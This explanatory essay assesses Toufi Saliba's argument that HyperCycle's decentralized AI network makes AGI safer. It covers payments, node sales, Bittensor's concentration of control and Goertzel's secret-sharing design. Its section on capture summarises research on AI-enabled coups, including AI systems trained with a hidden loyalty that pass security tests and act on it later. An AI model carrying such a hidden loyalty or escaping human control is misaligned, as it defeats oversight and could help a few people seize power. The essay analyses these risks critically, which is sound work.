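# Toufi Saliba's argument that decentralized AI networks make AGI safer than centralized control

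## Who Toufi Saliba is and how the HyperCycle network works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at a human level. People who expect it to arrive disagree about who should control it. Under centralized control, one company, laboratory or state decides how to build, use and change the system. Toufi Saliba, chief executive of the software company HyperCycle, argues that AGI will be safer if it grows out of a decentralized network. In such a network, AI programs with many owners work together through shared protocols, and no owner can command the rest. HyperCycle is his attempt to build one. Most critics of the idea write about decentralization in general and do not mention Saliba.

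Saliba described his own test for AGI in a 2024 episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, *Toufi Saliba on a Peer-to-Peer Network for AI Agents*. A person asks a machine what it would need to make itself ten times faster. Under this test, the machine is an AGI if it answers that it needs ten days and a billion dollars, with no human help. The test concerns self-improvement, so a machine could pass it while remaining worse than people at many things.

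Saliba's background is in cryptography and computer security. He says he sold his first AI company in 2002 and that his success rate as a founder is about 30 percent. According to TODAQ's own account in *Almost as Good as Paper*, he telephoned Dann Toliver, who had worked at NASA, in early 2016 with an idea for digital assets. Together they wrote TODA/IP, a protocol that lets machines exchange value without a bank or a shared ledger. By July 2017, Enterprise Times (2017) listed both men among the founders of TodaCorp, a Palo Alto company.

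HyperCycle came out of a partnership with Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services. Goertzel announced the project, which Saliba would lead, at a technology conference in Riyadh (Security MEA, *SingularityNET announced Hypercycle initiative at LEAP 2022*, 2022). Saliba says he began leading the company in October 2022. He also describes himself as global chair for international protocols for AI security at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

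Goertzel's side builds AI systems, and Saliba's side builds the connections between them, which he compared on the Mindplex Podcast to the synapses between neurons. Pandey (2024) reported in *HyperCycle Announces Strategic Split into Two Distinct Operations* that the project split in two in November 2024. The TODA team kept HyperCycle, which mixes open and closed software and is aimed at customers such as Microsoft and Google. SingularityNET's team took a fully open-source version called MettaCycle. The company called the split non-contentious.

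### What "decentralized" can mean

"Decentralized" can describe several arrangements that need not go together. One is ownership of the machines by many people. HyperCycle's basic unit is the node, a computer or software instance that runs agents and connects them to the network. An agent is an AI program that acts toward a goal and can call on other programs or services. Anyone may buy a node, so node ownership can spread widely. But Saliba is happy for owners to run their nodes on servers rented from Amazon, and a thousand owners who all did this would own very little hardware between them.

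Saliba favours what he calls autonomous decentralized governance, in which each node sets its own rules and depends on no central body or network-wide vote. He distinguishes this from democracy, in which a majority binds everyone. HyperCycle partly follows this model, since operators choose which services to host and developers set their own prices. But the company still sells the licences, and its *Developer Build Guide* lists the network-level services it provides, including the registry where customers find AI services and the interface that activates licences.

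A developer who releases open weights publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. HyperCycle does not require this. Saliba told the technology writer Ishan Pandey (2025), in *How HyperCycle Is Building the Internet for AI*, that every AI may take part, whether open source, closed source or a hybrid. A company could connect a secret model to the network and sell its answers without releasing the weights. When Saliba calls HyperCycle decentralized, he is mostly talking about ownership and rules, and the network could in principle succeed with no open models on it.

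### A payment between two agents

Saliba's main technical claim is that two agents who are strangers can do business without a third party. In such a deal, whoever goes first, by doing the work or by paying, risks getting nothing in return. People have long used banks to solve this problem, and more recently blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers keep consistent.

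He gives two reasons why agents cannot do the same, time and cost. He told The Jim Rutt Show that an agent moves on if it gets no response within about 100 milliseconds, and that going through Visa would take more than 200 milliseconds each way because nothing travels faster than light. That figure is too high, because light in optical fibre covers about 40,000 kilometres in 200 milliseconds, enough to circle the Earth. His cost argument is much better. He supposes that an agent would pay about 0.01 cent to have one page translated from Italian. Rutt, the host, reckoned that a card payment costs at least 25 cents, or 2,500 times the price of the translation.

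TODA/IP is supposed to get around this by using hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length string calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find other data that matches it. Someone who publishes a hash therefore commits to the data without revealing it.

In Saliba's example, agent A needs a page of Italian translated, and agent B translates Italian. A's owner has already placed ten dollars in the system as USDC, a digital token that the company Circle redeems for US dollars. A sends B a packet of less than 63 kilobytes containing the request, proof that A owns 0.01 cent, and a signature that transfers the money to B if B completes the work. B already holds the latest network-wide hash, a string of 32 characters, and checks A's proof against it. If the proof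 passes, B translates the page and sends it back.

Before B can spend the money, it must hash its record of the payment and the finished job and submit that hash to the network. The network joins this hash with others and hashes the result, repeating these steps until one string remains, which becomes the new network-wide hash. The network produces a new one every 10 to 15 seconds. Every node then holds a string that depends on B's record, and B can prove to any of them that the money is its own.

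The construction closely resembles a Merkle tree, which keeps proofs small. If a million payments go into one network-wide hash, B needs only about 20 intermediate hashes to show that its payment was among them, because doubling 20 times gives roughly a million. No node has to store everybody else's transactions. Robert Moir, HyperCycle's chief science officer, told DL News that each asset carries its own ledger, which the owner shows only to the other party in a transaction, while the network shares a single hash per "heartbeat".

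What happens between heartbeats is less clear. Suppose A signs the same 0.01 cent over to B and to a third agent within the same ten seconds. Both recipients check the last network-wide hash, which still lists A as the owner. When Rutt raised the worry about double spending, Saliba replied that the data structure makes it impossible for two devices to use the same numbered asset in the same block of time. He did not explain how, but referred to HyperCycle's core white paper for details. The loss on a single page would be trivial, but Saliba has promised sellers 100 percent certainty of payment, and he can keep that promise only if the network prevents double spending.

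There is a similar gap in verifying the work itself. B is paid only if it proves that it has done the job, in a form the buyer specifies. A program can easily check arithmetic, but it can't easily check the quality of a translation. Saliba seems to rely on reputation here, expecting agents to return to a translator that gets 99 percent of its work right. That may well be enough for a market in small services, though it is a commercial safeguard rather than a cryptographic one.

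There is little outside evidence on the TODA/IP protocol, and no independent technical assessment of it has been found. Saliba and Toliver published a summary of TODA on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a disclaimer that it offers recommendations, not definitive implementation details. Saliba says auditors have twice examined the contract that moves money in and out of the network, but that contract is separate from TODA/IP.

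The developer guide also describes a more ordinary payment process than the exchange between A and B, one that looks much like a prepaid account. Customers deposit a balance. A customer can ask for a cost estimate, then signs a request, and software on the node called the Node Manager verifies the signature and passes the request to the AI service. The service reports how much computing it used, and the Node Manager deducts the fee. HyperCycle leaves blockchain internals out of the guide, so the process may well use TODA/IP, but a developer who follows the guide deals with deposits and deductions.

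Ordinary money enters and leaves through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. The contract limits total withdrawals to the total deposited. Each use costs one or two dollars. At 0.01 cent a page, B must translate 10,000 pages to earn one dollar, which is about the fee for withdrawing it, and a million pages to bring a one-dollar fee down to 1 percent of the withdrawal. Saliba accepts this and says that most owners wait until they have built up a large balance. He hopes that much of the money will never leave, because agents will spend it on other agents.

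People cannot use the system to pay each other. Saliba says his team disabled this on purpose after an earlier version made enemies of both the banks and the blockchain companies.

### Node factories and their owners

HyperCycle mainly sells node factories, which are licences that can each produce up to 1,024 nodes over time. In 2024 Saliba quoted $160 for a single node and about $1,000 for a factory. A factory required the buyer to combine the licence with 1,024 of the company's HyPC tokens. Saliba compares the purchase to buying a coffee-shop franchise that comes with the right to open 1,024 branches.

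The comparison also explains why he cares so much about profit. A good manager who buys a café for a million dollars earns a yearly income from it, but also turns it into a business worth perhaps three million. Saliba thinks that people who run AI on the big cloud platforms lose that second gain to the platform. On HyperCycle, the owner of a popular translation agent would keep it. He imagines a node worth $100,000 that spreads to a thousand locations and becomes worth $100 million, all of which would belong to the owner. He also thinks too few developers would join a network just because it is good for humanity, so he wants each of them to make more money by joining. He calls this incentive a Trojan horse for decentralized AI, and he would welcome Microsoft and Facebook as participants on the same terms.

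Saliba illustrates the income with a figure of $10 a month per node, or about $10,000 a month for a full factory, over five to ten years. At 0.01 cent a job, each node would need 100,000 jobs a month to earn that. For every factory he had sold by April 2025 to earn that much, customers would have to spend about $6 billion a month on the network. He offered the figure loosely, not as a forecast, but it gives some idea of how much demand the plan needs.

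Saliba has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells the nodes whose spread he presents as a safety measure. Pandey's articles on the technology site HackerNoon also carry a notice that their author has a vested interest in the companies they cover.

### Sales and evidence of use

In early 2024 Saliba told Pandey, in *Navigating the AI Revolution*, that HyperCycle had gone from 500 licences sold to more than 300,000 in a year. By September 2024 his figure was over 500,000 node factories, and by April 2025 it was over 600,000. Since each factory can produce 1,024 nodes, he concluded that more than 600 million nodes are "inevitable".

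These figures count licences sold, whether or not they are in use. By early 2024 owners had activated 100 million HyPC tokens on the network. At 1,024 tokens per licence, that is about 98,000 licences, less than a third of the number sold. The machines using these licences were building up a record of time online. HyperCycle had not yet deployed the part of the system that lets them perform AI tasks for customers, although Saliba said that hardware suppliers in Paraguay, Finland and elsewhere had signed up. Later that year he said that most people who buy nodes do not want to run them.

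Later evidence of use is scarce. In his April 2025 interview with Pandey, Saliba spoke of supporting more than 1,000 small and medium-sized businesses, 100,000 developers and millions of users, but did not say who they were or what they ran. Moir, in an interview online by August 2025, was still looking forward to the launch of what he called the first real-world example of HyperCycle's marketplace. No published count of working agents or completed jobs for 2025 or 2026 has been found.

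The token's price gives an indirect hint of how much the network is used. On 22 November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *HyperCycle price* showed HyPC at an all-time low of about $0.002, down 99.8 percent from its peak in May 2023. All the tokens in circulation were worth about $323,000, and the site showed no trading in the previous 24 hours. At that price, the 1,024 tokens for one factory would cost about two dollars, whereas in 2024 they made up most of the factory's $1,000 cost. The price does not measure jobs done, and because HyperCycle's customers can pay in dollars, the network could in theory be busy even if the token were nearly worthless. Still, if activating a factory requires the tokens, a rush of owners putting factories to work should push the price up, and there is no sign of such a rise.

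## Saliba's case that many owners make AGI safer

Most of Saliba's safety argument would apply to any network with enough owners, so weak demand for HyPC tokens does not refute it. The argument has five premises, which he has laid out in pieces in a 2018 article and in interviews and talks since.

1. Someone will eventually exploit any system of central control, perhaps from inside, and a well-meaning controller may hand over to a worse one. Saliba wrote this in AI for Good's *Is Blockchain a branch of AI*, shortly before the May 2018 AI for Good summit of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.
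2. Whoever controls AGI alone will have immense power over everyone else. In February 2024 he told Pandey that control by a single entity would be very detrimental to humans.
3. A billion owners will never all agree to do harm. He said this on the Mindplex Podcast in May 2024.
4. The network as a whole will be more capable than any one member, so no member can overpower the rest. He made this point in the same episode.
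5. Profit will draw in even Microsoft and Google, so the network can reach AGI first. He argued this on the Mindplex Podcast and, later in 2024, on The Jim Rutt Show.

Saliba's speaker biography for a 2024 conference, CoinDesk's *Toufi Saliba* (2024), calls the internet of AI the most probable path to a safer AGI.

### Why he distrusts a single controller

Saliba begins his 2018 article with the point that each side in a war usually believes its intentions are good, but what is good for one side is rarely good for everyone. He asks how 300 AI scientists meeting in Geneva could be sure their "AI for Good" was any different. Even if they made an AI that was good for everyone, they might pass it to someone who changed it. An attack could also come from the people already in control, which would make defences against outsiders useless.

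This is a good argument about how risk accumulates over time. If a bad controller had a 1 percent chance of taking over each year, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years would be about 40 percent. Saliba goes further and says that a single central control system is not possible, because "it will be exploited eventually". He offers little support for this beyond the general record of history. His case doesn't need this stronger claim, since a substantial risk would be reason enough to look for an alternative.

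On the Mindplex Podcast, Saliba suggested asking anyone who wants to build AGI first, and promises to use it well, whether they would be content for their opponent to build it first. He says none of them would. This test counters the claim that central control is safe no matter who holds it. It is weaker support for a decentralized network, because a company that distrusts its rival may distrust a network containing that rival and a billion strangers even more.

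He also thinks there is little time. He told Pandey that hardly anything will stop people from developing AI, so they might as well make sure it grows in a decentralized way. Goertzel argued on the podcast that the infrastructure has to come first, because once someone has built an AGI it will be too late to work out how to spread its ownership. Saliba agreed that it would be "game over". The machine-made transcript attributes many of Goertzel's words, apparently including this argument, to the host, Lisa Rein.

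### Disagreement as a safeguard

On The Jim Rutt Show, Saliba, who has a beard, imagined a company that reaches AGI first and thinks it ethical to eliminate people with beards. In his example, the AI is a trillion times more intelligent than all of humanity and would find plenty of ways to do it. But if the whole world reaches AGI together, he asked, how could anyone persuade it to do that? People cannot agree even on what "ethics" means, and he thinks this weakness would then protect them.

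He described building the same safeguard into the AGI itself by dividing its parts among different owners. Chinese owners might hold the engine that turns camera images into three-dimensional objects, American owners the part that handles perception, and German owners the translators. The AGI would need all of these parts, as a body needs both fingers and a brain, and no single owner could direct the whole system.

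The beard example helps explain why Saliba separates decentralized governance from democracy. If a billion owners took binding votes, someone who wanted to eliminate people with beards would need just over 500 million supporters. That is a lot, but majorities have often been willing to harm minorities. Autonomous decentralized governance has no such votes. On the Mindplex Podcast, Saliba called most blockchain governance "kind of cute" and compared it to corporate proxy voting. He also objected that a node that relies on a blockchain depends on how that blockchain reaches consensus.

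Goertzel was more moderate. He expected the network to need some voting, but thought it foolish to let any one scheme control the future of superintelligence. He would rather have many sub-networks try different schemes.

The safeguard requires a billion different people, not just a billion nodes. At 1,024 nodes per factory, about 977,000 factories could produce a billion nodes. Unless the factory owners sold nodes to others, fewer than a million people would own the whole network.

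### Why the network should be stronger, and first

Saliba expects the network to be stronger because its agents can ask each other for help. He imagines a robot at a door with a sign in Aramaic, which it cannot read. It asks its neighbours, finds an agent with a proven record in Aramaic, and learns within about 50 milliseconds that it should push the door. With enough of these exchanges, he says, the strongest single party might reach 63 on a scale of intelligence from 1 to 100, while the world as a whole reached 99. The numbers are illustrative, and he does not say what the scale measures.

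Saliba relies on big companies' customers to bring those companies into the network. Suppose a business pays Microsoft 8 cents per document to turn scanned pages into text, connects this service to a HyperCycle node, and sells the results to other agents for 10 cents. Microsoft earns its usual fee, the business keeps 2 cents, and the network can use Microsoft's AI without anyone asking Microsoft's permission. Saliba expects Microsoft's chief executive to tell shareholders that revenue is up, and expects the same to happen at Google and Amazon, until none of these companies thinks it can control AI.

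He also told Pandey that decentralized AI needs to be cheaper than existing services, or progress will slow. In the Microsoft example it is more expensive, since a buyer could pay Microsoft 8 cents directly. Some agents might pay the extra 2 cents to avoid opening an account, but a reseller of this kind seems unlikely to undercut its own supplier.

Rutt pressed Saliba on how quickly decentralized AGI could be developed. Goertzel had admitted to Rutt that nobody can guarantee it will arrive before an AGI built by Google, the Chinese army or the US National Security Agency. Saliba replied that he works on the network and knows how fast it can progress. His answer shows his confidence, but listeners have no way to check the claim from it.

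### What Saliba concedes

Saliba said on the Mindplex Podcast that nobody can guarantee decentralized AGI will benefit humanity, because nobody can know how something more intelligent than themselves will act. But he argues that nobody has shown any central controller to be more likely to be safe. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he had not seen a more secure proposal than decentralized AI in his years with the ACM, a professional society for computing, and the IEEE.

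This is a fair reply to someone who assumes central control is safe. But nobody has shown that decentralized AGI is more likely to be safe either, so the question is open. Goertzel, who argues for the decentralized route in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, was more even-handed than Saliba on the podcast. He said that neither structure is a magical path to safety and that people can do either one well or stupidly.

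Another of Saliba's remarks is more of a problem for his argument. He said that the AGI that emerges from the network would be free to work out for itself what is better, and that something more intelligent is likely to make great decisions on its own. SuperAI's *Internet of A.I* (2024), the organisers' summary of a talk he gave the following month, likewise says that he stressed "AI self-ownership and sovereignty". If the AGI decides for itself, it would not need the billion owners' agreement, so their disagreements would no longer keep it safe.

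Saliba himself argues that owners might lose control of AGI. He compares a company that plans to control AGI to a mosquito that plans to control a city. By that comparison, a billion owners would not do much better than one, especially if they could not agree on anything.

Saliba does give a reason to expect the AGI to be friendly. He says it would have no cause to fight humans over matter or energy, because there is far more of both beyond the Earth. But an AGI might still start with what was nearest. And if great intelligence does tend to produce good decisions, an AGI that escaped Google's control would make good decisions too. So the argument for many owners has to rest on the period when people can still tell the AGI what to do.

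### Harms that need only one owner

Saliba's 2018 article presents Bitcoin as a model for secure AI. Bitcoin keeps working when some participants fail or cheat, and it resists attacks in which one party poses as many. An attacker needs roughly half of the network's computing power to rewrite its record of payments, so having many participants protects the record. But it does not stop a person from using their own bitcoins to pay a willing seller for a crime.

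The same limit applies to the claim that a billion owners will never agree to do harm. Their disagreement prevents harms that need most of them to consent, such as turning the entire network against one group of people, but not harms that one owner can do alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one owner in a million is willing to do serious harm, and that owners decide independently.

| Owners | Expected number willing to do harm | Chance that there is at least one |
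|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A thousand people out of a billion are far from a majority, but they are enough for any harm that takes only one person, or a few hundred if they can find each other. Adding owners makes it less likely that all of them will take part in causing harm, but more likely that one of them will cause harm alone.

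The table does not show that central control is safer. People who fight their way to sole control of an AGI are not a random sample, and one in a million is probably far too low a rate for them. A sole controller could also do much more damage than one owner among a billion. But central control does give regulators and engineers somewhere to put safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, points out that existing policies and technical safeguards assume that large companies run AI in big data centres.

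Owners with good intentions can also do harm. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which is not about Saliba or AI networks. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

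When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. Suppose an action is harmful, and each person who considers it has a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If 100 people judge independently and any of them can act, the chance of a mistake is about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent if one person decides.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to the group's view, for example by talking it over or holding a vote. Owners on Saliba's network could choose to do this, but his form of governance has no binding votes, so the owner who is both the most confident and the most mistaken would still be free to go ahead.

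Dividing the parts of an AGI between countries does not solve the problem either, because the owners of the parts are in business to sell their services. Saliba's translation agent checks that the buyer can pay, but not what the translation is for. Someone with a harmful project could buy perception from the Americans and translation from the Germans without either agreeing to the project or even knowing about it. Owners could refuse suspicious jobs, but they would lose money, and Saliba relies on money to hold the network together.

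### When the network needs to act together

Saliba's best answer to the lone attacker is that the rest of the network is stronger. An attacker with an AI at level 63 would face a world at level 99. Owners can provide some of this defence without agreeing with one another. Each can protect their own node and refuse to deal with agents that behave badly, much as each email provider blocks spam on its own.

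The 99 refers to what all the agents could do together, and Saliba's main safeguard is that their owners will not agree. But some threats need a joint response, and disagreement can prevent that too. Suppose an AI service turns out to be dangerous, and owners who run 99 percent of a billion nodes stop running it. The other 10 million nodes can keep running it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also mention cases in which a good outcome needs everyone to cooperate and any one party can spoil it.

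A dangerous service would also be hard to shut down, because Saliba wants the network to be unstoppable. He told the Mindplex Podcast about a senior Microsoft engineer who realised that nobody could stop a customer from connecting Microsoft's services to the network. Saliba replied that this was the idea. He also said that a skilled owner can secure a node on Amazon's servers so well that Amazon can only shut it down, and that the owner can spread other nodes across every cloud provider. This would protect honest owners and criminals equally well from a company or government that wanted to stop them.

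Still, HyperCycle could presumably remove a dangerous service from its registry. That might work well, but the safety would then come from a central authority.

### Secure payment and safe conduct

Saliba often talks about security, usually meaning the security of transactions. Asked on the Mindplex Podcast how HyperCycle's cryptography ensures "safe AI transactions", he talked about proofs that work was done and payment received. In April 2025 he told Pandey that he expects more than 99 percent of collaborations between agents to be between strangers.

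If the protocol works as he describes, a seller knows that it will get its money, and can prove months later that it did a certain kind of job. This is useful to know about a stranger, but it does not show that the job was harmless. An agent that writes fraudulent emails for 0.01 cent each could sell 10,000 of them for a dollar, collect every payment and build an excellent reputation among fraudsters, with valid cryptographic proof of each sale.

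Saliba says that a node that does not follow the protocol cannot communicate with the others, just as he cannot understand someone who speaks to him in Turkish. But the fraudulent agent does follow the protocol, so the network would not exclude it. Secure payment would even help the agent, because customers could place orders without trusting it or knowing who runs it.

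## Whether spreading ownership prevents capture

Spreading ownership does little to stop harms that one person can cause alone. It should work better against capture, in which one party gains effective control of a system meant to serve many. Saliba's fear of capture has serious support.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

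Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace staff with AI that obeys nobody else. The head of an AI company could train systems with a hidden loyalty. These systems would pass every security test and act on that loyalty only once the army depended on them. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, gaining power until nobody could stop them. Their proposed remedies include having AI developers share their best systems with several parties and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

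Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single AGI project would make these routes easier. With several projects, rival experts can look for hidden loyalties and have a reason to expose them. Each company also has to sell its best systems to keep up with the others. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Rules could require it to share access, but it might ignore them if it became powerful enough.

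Forethought, a research organisation, guesses that one AGI project would be worse than several, but says this is very uncertain. A single project might protect its models better from theft and would have no Western rivals to race against.

This supports Saliba's distrust of a single controller, but the comparison is between one project and a few. Three or four well-regulated laboratories could provide the rival experts and competing sellers, so Saliba needs a further argument that a billion owners would be safer than four companies.

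### Who controls Bittensor

A network can also start with many owners and end up with a few in charge. The best evidence comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for supplying AI services. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of task, such as translation or storage. Miners do the work and validators score it. Holders of TAO can stake their tokens on a validator, locking them up to support it in return for part of its earnings.

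Bittensor weights each validator's score by the stake behind it. It also lowers any score above the highest level that validators with at least half the stake support. If one validator has 60 percent of the stake and gives a miner 2 out of 10, while all the others give 9, the miner ends up with a 2. Anyone who controls more than half the stake can therefore hold down the score and income of any miner in the subnet.

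Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how many wallets it would take to hold a majority of the stake in a subnet. They collected daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets were enough for a majority.

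Rewards also depended more on stake than on quality. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Among miners, the correlation between reward and a score for trustworthy work was only 0.10 to 0.30.

The 90 percent figure probably overstates Bittensor's inequality, because it includes miners, who need little stake to take part. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held about 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. Some of that stake may belong to people who could move it to another validator. But one person can own many wallets, which would make control more concentrated than the figures show. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which builds its own decentralized AI.

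They did find that larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so time and growth may help. They also tested a cap that would count any stake above the 88th percentile as equal to it. This raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. But a large holder could get around a cap by splitting tokens among many wallets, unless the network could detect that the wallets had the same owner.

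Their data end just before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets. The network has since grown, and *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026. A dispute the following month suggests control is still a problem.

Covenant AI, which had trained a large language model on Bittensor, left the network in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of still running the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people hold the keys that approve upgrades, and Dare said that Steeves controlled all three and had cut off Covenant's income.

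According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to do that. He said that he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets and that this affected their income just as anyone's sale would. He did not answer the claim about the three key-holders. Even if his reply is accurate, a large holder can reduce a developer's income by selling tokens, and upgrades for the whole network go through three people.

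### Votes by token and votes by reputation

Many blockchain networks make decisions by vote, with one vote per token. Someone who buys more than half of the tokens can outvote everyone else, however many other members there are. Goertzel accepts that very large holders, whom traders call "whales", can capture this kind of governance.

Saliba's answer is to have no network-wide votes, so there is no majority to buy. This prevents one kind of capture, but the Bittensor dispute was about upgrade keys and token sales, not a vote. HyperCycle also needs someone to update its software, and the company runs its registry. Whoever controls the updates and the registry has some power over every node, even if each node sets its own rules.

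Goertzel would keep some voting but weight it by reputation, with constitutional limits on what the network may decide. Reputation is harder to buy than tokens, as long as the people who award it do not depend on the rich. On Bittensor they do, because validators earn more when they agree with the stake-weighted majority. Lui and Sun found that validators with more stake tended to have higher trust scores, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.65, so a vote weighted by those scores would still favour the largest holders. Goertzel describes governance capture as an unsolved engineering problem.

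### Copying the network

Covenant had published its model under an open licence, so it could leave Bittensor without losing its work. The freedom to copy a project and run it under separate control, which programmers call forking, is a valuable protection against capture because a controller who treats members badly may lose them. But it also lets someone take a copy for harmful purposes.

Goertzel treats forking as the central issue in the case for decentralized AGI. Open weights are easy to fork, and anyone can train away their safety features. He argues that a network is harder to fork, since much of its ability comes from its members' constantly updated knowledge, their reputations and their dealings with each other. A thief could copy the code but not these, and would fall further behind as the network grew.

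Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, proposes to strengthen this protection with cryptography. The method has four steps.

1. Find an ability that only the whole network can have. In Goertzel's AI system, Hyperon, a logic engine usually has many possible next steps, and a controller chooses between them. A controller that has learned from biology, finance and many other fields should choose better than one that knows a single field.
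2. Split the controller into secret shares and give them to different nodes. To share the number 7 among three nodes, for example, one could give them 15, −20 and 12. The shares add up to 7, but if they are random enough, any two of them reveal practically nothing about it.
3. Let the nodes calculate with their shares without putting them together. If each node doubles its share, the new shares add up to 14, which is twice the secret, although no node has seen the 7. Multiparty computation extends this idea to harder calculations. In Goertzel's design, it would reveal the controller's next step but never the controller itself.
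4. Require more nodes to take part when the task is more dangerous. A question that combined biology and chemistry might need trusted nodes from both fields, along with independent validators. A harmless question might need no special approval.

Encrypted calculation takes a lot of computing power, so most of the reasoning would run without encryption and only the controller's choices would need protection. Goertzel wants the whole network to be able to exceed the level of capability at which an AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, while everything a thief could steal stays below that level.

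He acknowledges that this could fail. An attacker could watch the network's answers for a long time and train an imitation, or create enough fake nodes to approve a dangerous task. Nodes with genuine authority could also approve one. A young network would not yet have the protection, because its controller would not have learned much. Even a weak copy might be dangerous. Goertzel imagines terrorists making a bioweapon with an AI a tenth as intelligent as the network.

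Researchers have already built a simpler system. *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters, trained over 40 days on 330 nodes, most of which used consumer graphics chips. Each participant held only one stage of the model, so nobody had all the weights. But the stages were not encrypted shares, and participants who together held all of them could presumably have assembled the model.

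Goertzel's remedy would also make capture worse if it happened, because honest owners could not copy the AGI and take it with them if they left. Someone who gained enough nodes to approve any task would control the whole system, and everyone else would have to stay or start again.

Goertzel's method is an early proposal for a different network, and HyperCycle has the opposite problem. As Saliba describes it, each HyperCycle owner keeps a complete agent, so owners can leave easily, but those who mean harm can also take their agents with them.

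### Many owners, few suppliers

Someone could also control a network through the products its members use. Suppose a million owners build their agents on the same company's model. If the company had given that model a hidden loyalty, of the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, every agent would have it. Disagreement among the owners might not prevent a coup, because none of them would know about the loyalty.

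Accidents can spread in the same way. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail on a typical day, and the chance that more than half of the 1,000 fail is practically zero. If all the failures come from one fault in a shared model, the whole network has a 1 percent chance of failing at once each day.

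Decentralized projects often depend on shared suppliers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could help train Covenant's model, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants exchanged their updates through a single company's storage service, Cloudflare's. Marin, an open research project, is training a model with 535 billion parameters on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Neither case shows a supplier trying to steer a project, but either project would have struggled if its supplier had withdrawn.

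HyperCycle's owners are free to use different models, chips and clouds, and the network would be safer if they did. But they are in business, so if one model is the best value for translation, most translation agents will probably use it.

### Whether the network can get there first

These protections will matter little if one company builds AGI before the network does. In 2024 Saliba forecast that AGI would arrive before 2028 or 2029, which leaves the network little time.

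The most ambitious decentralized projects train a single model on computers in many places. During training, the computers have to keep sharing their adjustments to the model's billions of numbers. Data centres have very fast connections for this, but at typical home upload speeds the standard method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

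To avoid this, participants can train separately between exchanges and then share a compressed version of their changes to the model. Lidin and colleagues had each participant take 30 training steps between exchanges and compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146. Their 72-billion-parameter model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. That is impressive for strangers working over the internet, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues published their report in March 2026.

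Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as Grok 4. Decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year and leading ones about 5-fold. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, because their developers would struggle to gather enough computers. Some methods that save bandwidth also make training less efficient.

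Newer results give little reason to expect a faster catch-up. Covenant's model took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, according to a common rule of thumb that multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, then by six. This total is within the range Epoch AI had already reported for decentralized runs. The Agora run, from July 2026, was much smaller.

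Open-weight models are a stronger challenge to the leading laboratories, because their developers can train them in ordinary data centres. By the same rule, Marin's run needs about five times as much computation as Covenant's. Open Athena called the Marin run the largest open, live training run in history when it began in September 2026, and expected the main phase to finish on 1 December. But it still needs far less computation than Grok 4, a 2025 model, did.

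Better methods for training over long distances will not necessarily spread ownership either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large cloud companies could use them to connect their own data centres. The computers training a model would then be in many places but still belong to one company.

Saliba could reply that HyperCycle doesn't need to train a giant model, since its members can resell access to the best models on the market. Goertzel expects Hyperon to reach AGI on ordinary computers. If he is right, the laboratories' advantage in computing power would matter much less. He has not yet shown that Hyperon can rival their best models.

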